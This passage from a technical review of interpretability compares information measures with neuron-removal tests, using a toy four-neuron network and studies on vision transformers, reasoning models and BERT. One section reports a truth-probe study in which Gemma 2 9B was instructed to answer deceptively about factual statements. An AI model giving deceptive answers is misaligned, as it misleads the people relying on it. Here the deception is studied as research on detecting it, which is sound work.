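A, B and C have the same information score, although the network cannot use C. Removing any one of the three changes nothing, but the network needs at least one of A and B. D behaves like the constant neuron in the earlier cat-logit example. Zeroing it does as much damage as zeroing A and B together, but replacing it with its mean does none.

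A and B differ from C in the last column. Switching A on when $s$ is 0 makes the network output 1, while switching C on has no effect.

The methods in earlier sections would give very different accounts of this network.

| Method | What it would report |
|---|---|
| Mutual information, one neuron at a time | A, B and C tied at 1 bit, D last |
| Partial information decomposition | 1 bit of redundancy between any two of A, B and C; no synergy with D |
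| Information flow, scaled by outgoing weights | A and B |
| Relay information of A and B as a group | 0 bits, because C holds the same bit |
| Smallest informative set (Markov blanket) | A, B or C, any one of them |
| Exact knockoffs | no neurons, because the copies make every test statistic zero |
| Noise fitted to one input | A or B when the output is 1, both when it is 0 |
| Pruning to the fewest neurons that preserve every prediction | A and D, or B and D |
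| Zeroing one neuron at a time | D |
| Zeroing every single neuron and every pair | D alone, and A with B |

Only the last method finds all three neurons the network needs and leaves out C. The noise method also leaves out C, but it gives D zero bits because noise with D's mean and variance is the same as D's usual activation. The Markov blanket, which is not unique here, could consist of C alone.

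### Image tokens that hold a count

Neuron C has counterparts in trained networks. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in artificial images with 1 to 10 objects. The model reached 100% accuracy on training and test images. It represents each patch of an image as a vector, called a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image for the final answer.

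Huang and Chang trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the true count from one token's activations. This measures the information that linear predictors can use. They also ran the model on pairs of images, such as an image of two objects and the same image with one object removed. They copied a token's activations from one run into the same layer of the other and checked whether the answer changed to match the image the activations came from.

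| Token | Layers | Accuracy of the probe | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present in both images | middle | low | yes |
| Object present in both images | final | above 90% | no |
| CLS | middle | above 90% | no |
| CLS | final | above 90% | yes |

The general pattern held in 20 pairs of images. In the final layers, the object tokens resemble neuron C, since they hold the count but no longer affect the answer. If the classifier reads only CLS, the object tokens in the last layer's output cannot affect the answer by design.

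The result for CLS in the middle layers has another possible explanation. Later layers keep writing information from the object tokens into CLS, so they could correct a count that Huang and Chang replaced. CLS would then resemble neuron A, which has a backup, more than neuron C. Replacing CLS and the object tokens together would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result for middle-layer object tokens is more surprising, because copying one can change the answer from 1 to 2 even though the same object is in both images. A token with a low probe score can still carry information about the count. The probe was linear, had only 750 training images, and had to choose among ten counts, while this change only requires distinguishing one object from two. Further tests suggest that the tokens hold an imprecise count. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from a three-object image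 into a version with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3.

### Features that a truth probe reads

A probe can read a mixture of features that the model uses and features that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. The probe's direction in layer 20 separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

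A sparse autoencoder split the layer's activations into 16,384 features, which were ranked in two ways: by how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how strongly the difference between the logits for "True" and "False" responded to a small change in the feature. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common, about nine times as many as expected by chance but only 11% of each list.

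Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time and measured how often the model's answer changed and how much the probe's output changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe direction and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
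| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's reading more than three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It also took away more of the layer's activations (13.9% of the vector's length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why fewer answers changed.

However, these results are stronger evidence that the network uses readable information than the study's title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. The most effective set of features came from a mask that Tiwari and colleagues trained only to reproduce the probe's reading, without using the model's answers. Unlike the ranking by direction, the mask took account of how active each feature was. The ranking by direction was a poor measure of information, because a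 feature that is always zero can match the probe's direction perfectly but carry no information. The gradient ranking, which did use the model's answers, was no better on its own.

The removal method leaves some doubt about what the effective features contribute. In one test, removing the features high in both rankings changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features control the output. But removing a feature that raised the score for "True" by the same amount on every statement would produce the same pattern, as setting neuron D's activation to zero does. Replacing the features with their means would show whether their variation between statements matters.

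### A reasoning model with distributed information

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a sharper separation between the information present in a network and the information it uses. They studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level internal state, without writing out its reasoning. Linear probes on the high-level state detected whether a Sudoku digit appeared twice in its row (88.3% accuracy) and whether the model's path through a maze was valid (95.7%). Removing the directions these probes used had little effect on performance, about the same as removing random directions.

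The probes may have found less information than these accuracies suggest. The model's path was valid in about 93% of mazes, so always guessing "valid" would be nearly as accurate as the probe on the high-level state. The probe on the low-level state, at 92.1%, was no better than that. The probes for whether a Sudoku cell was correct reached about 83%, but the model filled about 82% of cells correctly, so always guessing "correct" would do almost as well. Removing a direction that carries almost no information should not do much damage. Where a probe did find information, other directions in the 512-dimensional state may have held it too, as B does for A.

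Rodrigues and Kang also trained sparse autoencoders on the states and removed either the 50 most active features or 50 random ones. Removing the most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points and removing random ones lowered it by 3.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state. But a feature's activity does not measure how much information it carries about the answer, so this test does not compare informative features with uninformative ones. The intervention also replaces the state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which could cause part of both drops. In a version of the model trained differently, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points.

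Changing a whole state had much larger effects, but their size depended on what replaced it. In the maze task, zeroing the low-level state at any one step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 percentage points. Replacing it with the low-level state from another maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onward. The network may be able to rebuild a missing state from the maze and the high-level state, but keep using a wrong one. Similarly, in the four-neuron network, switching A off does no harm, but switching it on at the wrong time causes an error.

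### Small signals with large effects

A direction can also have a large effect while accounting for very little of a layer's activity. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. They computed the direction that runs from a model's average representation of images to its average representation of text, and removed it while the model answered text-only questions.

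In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at one layer lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. The direction accounts for only 0.14% of the hidden state's squared length after the layer's mean is subtracted. In another model, BAGEL, a probe that read a single direction in the image-understanding pathway reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

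Removing a direction can also have no selective effect because the researchers chose the wrong direction. In the larger Chameleon-30B, removing the direction had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the direction again, from real images processed in the model's usual way, removing the new direction hurt navigation by 33.2 points more than it hurt logical expressions.

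### Direct comparisons of the two kinds of selection

A full comparison would choose two sets of neurons of equal size from the same layer, one by mutual information with the prediction and the other by the measured effect of removing the neurons. It would then measure the information in each set and the damage from removing it. No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

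Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by information and then removed them, but did not compare them with a set of neurons chosen by the effect of removing them. Venkatesh and colleagues' editing tests of information flow and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' tests of synergistic attention heads also lack such a comparison. Bian and colleagues did compare IBCircuit with a method that removes connections, but IBCircuit worked almost as well without its information penalty.

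Hintze and Adami found the closest numerical match between information and use. Their measure, relay information, predicted moderately well how much damage removing groups of neurons would do to an ordinary digit classifier. They designed it to exclude neurons like C, which copy a useful neuron but have no influence of their own, but in the four-neuron network it gives A and B no credit instead. They also recognized the problem that neuron D illustrates, which is that a neuron's apparent importance depends on the value it is forced to take. If a neuron is always at 1, forcing it to 1 would make it look useless, while forcing it to −1 might break the network. They chose zero as the closest equivalent to deleting the neuron.

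Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings of the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT. The variable was a grammatical property of a word, such as tense or gender, and not the model's output. The rankings worked as follows:

- The Gaussian method adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that most improves a classifier of the property.
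- The linear method trains a classifier on all the neurons and ranks them by the size of their weights.
- The "probeless" method ranks neurons by how much their mean activation differs between values of the property.

For small sets, the Gaussian ranking generally gave the most accurate classification, and the probeless ranking usually gave the least accurate. Antverg and Belinkov then changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons to see whether the model would change only the relevant property, for example by predicting "made" instead of "makes". The table shows how often this happened in the last layer, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

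| Property | Gaussian | Linear | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 41% (120) | 51% (60) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 16% (140) | 23% (150) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 16% (110) | 26% (130) | 35% (60) |

The ranking that found the best small sets for reading the property was therefore the worst for changing it. Redundancy is a likely reason. A method that looks for a small informative set gains nothing by including a copy of a neuron it has already chosen, but an effective intervention has to change the copies too. In the four-neuron network, A alone is enough to read the output, but zeroing A leaves B unchanged.

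The comparison also favours the probeless ranking. Antverg and Belinkov changed a property by shifting each neuron's activation in proportion to the difference between its means for the two values, and the probeless method ranks neurons by this same difference. They shifted the top-ranked neuron by eight times the difference, far beyond its usual activation for the new value. A ranking could do well in this test because extreme activations of its neurons affect the model's output, even if the model relies on other neurons for ordinary text.

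Zeroing the neurons would have led to a very different conclusion. In Spanish, shifting the activations of the 50 second-layer neurons that the probeless method ranked highest for gender caused errors on 49% of words, while zeroing the same neurons caused errors on only 1%. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the output.

### The case for measuring information

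An information measure shows how much an observer could learn about the output by reading a set of neurons. A researcher can calculate it from recordings of the network in normal use, without creating unnatural activations, and one set of recordings is enough to score every neuron. The measure also gives credit to both neurons in a pair where each can compensate for the loss of the other, whereas a test that removes one neuron at a time can miss both.

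Mutual information also detects any form of statistical dependence. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on every cat picture and either −1 or 1, equally often, on dog pictures. Its mean is zero for both classes, so it has no linear correlation with the class and a linear probe on it would fail. Its mutual information with the class is still 1 bit if the classes are equally common. Most of the studies of trained networks above lose this advantage because they use a linear probe instead of mutual information.

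Information measures can also show what a network represents even when the current output doesn't depend on it. A later part of the network might use C for a different task, or on inputs outside the sample. But C and A get the same high score, so the score alone doesn't show whether the current output depends on a neuron.

### The case for removing neurons

A removal test changes the activations of a set of neurons, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures the change in the model's own output. It therefore rules out C immediately. The researcher doesn't have to estimate probabilities, choose bins or train a probe. The test also works on a single input, where mutual information is undefined or zero.

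Its main weakness is that it misses backups. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In overdetermination, several components cause the same effect at once, as A and B do. In preemption, one component suppresses the effect of another, which takes over only if the first is removed. Researchers had already found preemption in language models, where "backup" attention heads compensate for the loss of others, but the paper noted that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. Qin and colleagues later found four neurons in a small Llama model, any one of which could prevent a collapse. These may be an example of either form.

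Testing every combination of neurons would solve the problem in principle, but this search is NP-hard, according to the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021). Mueller also rejects the argument that missing a few neurons is acceptable when there are so many. Some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, so removal tests could consistently miss the same parts of a network's computation.

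Removal can also push the network into abnormal states. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Replacing both with their means puts them at the centre, a combination that no input produces. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, zeroing 80–90% of a layer's neurons caused many errors, but most of the wrong words were meaningless punctuation. Such errors show that the model has broken down but reveal little about how it represents gender or tense.

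Finally, a neuron can affect an intermediate step without measurably affecting the output. Researchers had traced how the small language model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, and had found an important feature for "the next number" with no visible inputs. Mueller repeated the analysis using that feature's activation as the output variable instead of the model's prediction, and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

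### Using both

The two measurements can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Information can narrow down which combinations to remove, and removal can identify the neurons that the network reads. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* describes a similar shortcut, in which researchers group neurons by correlation before removing them. A combined procedure could have four steps:

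1. Record activations on ordinary inputs and group the neurons that carry the same information about the model's output.
2. Replace the activations of a whole group with those from another input, which keeps each activation within its normal range.
3. If the output changes, change the group's members one at a time, in both directions. Mueller recommends activating silent components as well as switching off active ones.
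4. Test neurons that hardly vary separately, with both zero and the mean.

In the four-neuron network, the first step puts A, B and C in one group, and replacing the group's activations lowers accuracy to 50%. The third step shows that switching on A or B can change the output, but switching on C cannot. The fourth step shows that the network needs D to be on, but that D does not help distinguish the two outputs.

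This procedure would still miss neurons that are informative only in combination, such as an exclusive-or pair, unless the first step also measured the information in pairs or larger groups. In the third step, changing activations can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as Barez and colleagues warn. A neuron that changes the output when forced on may not have influenced it on the original input.
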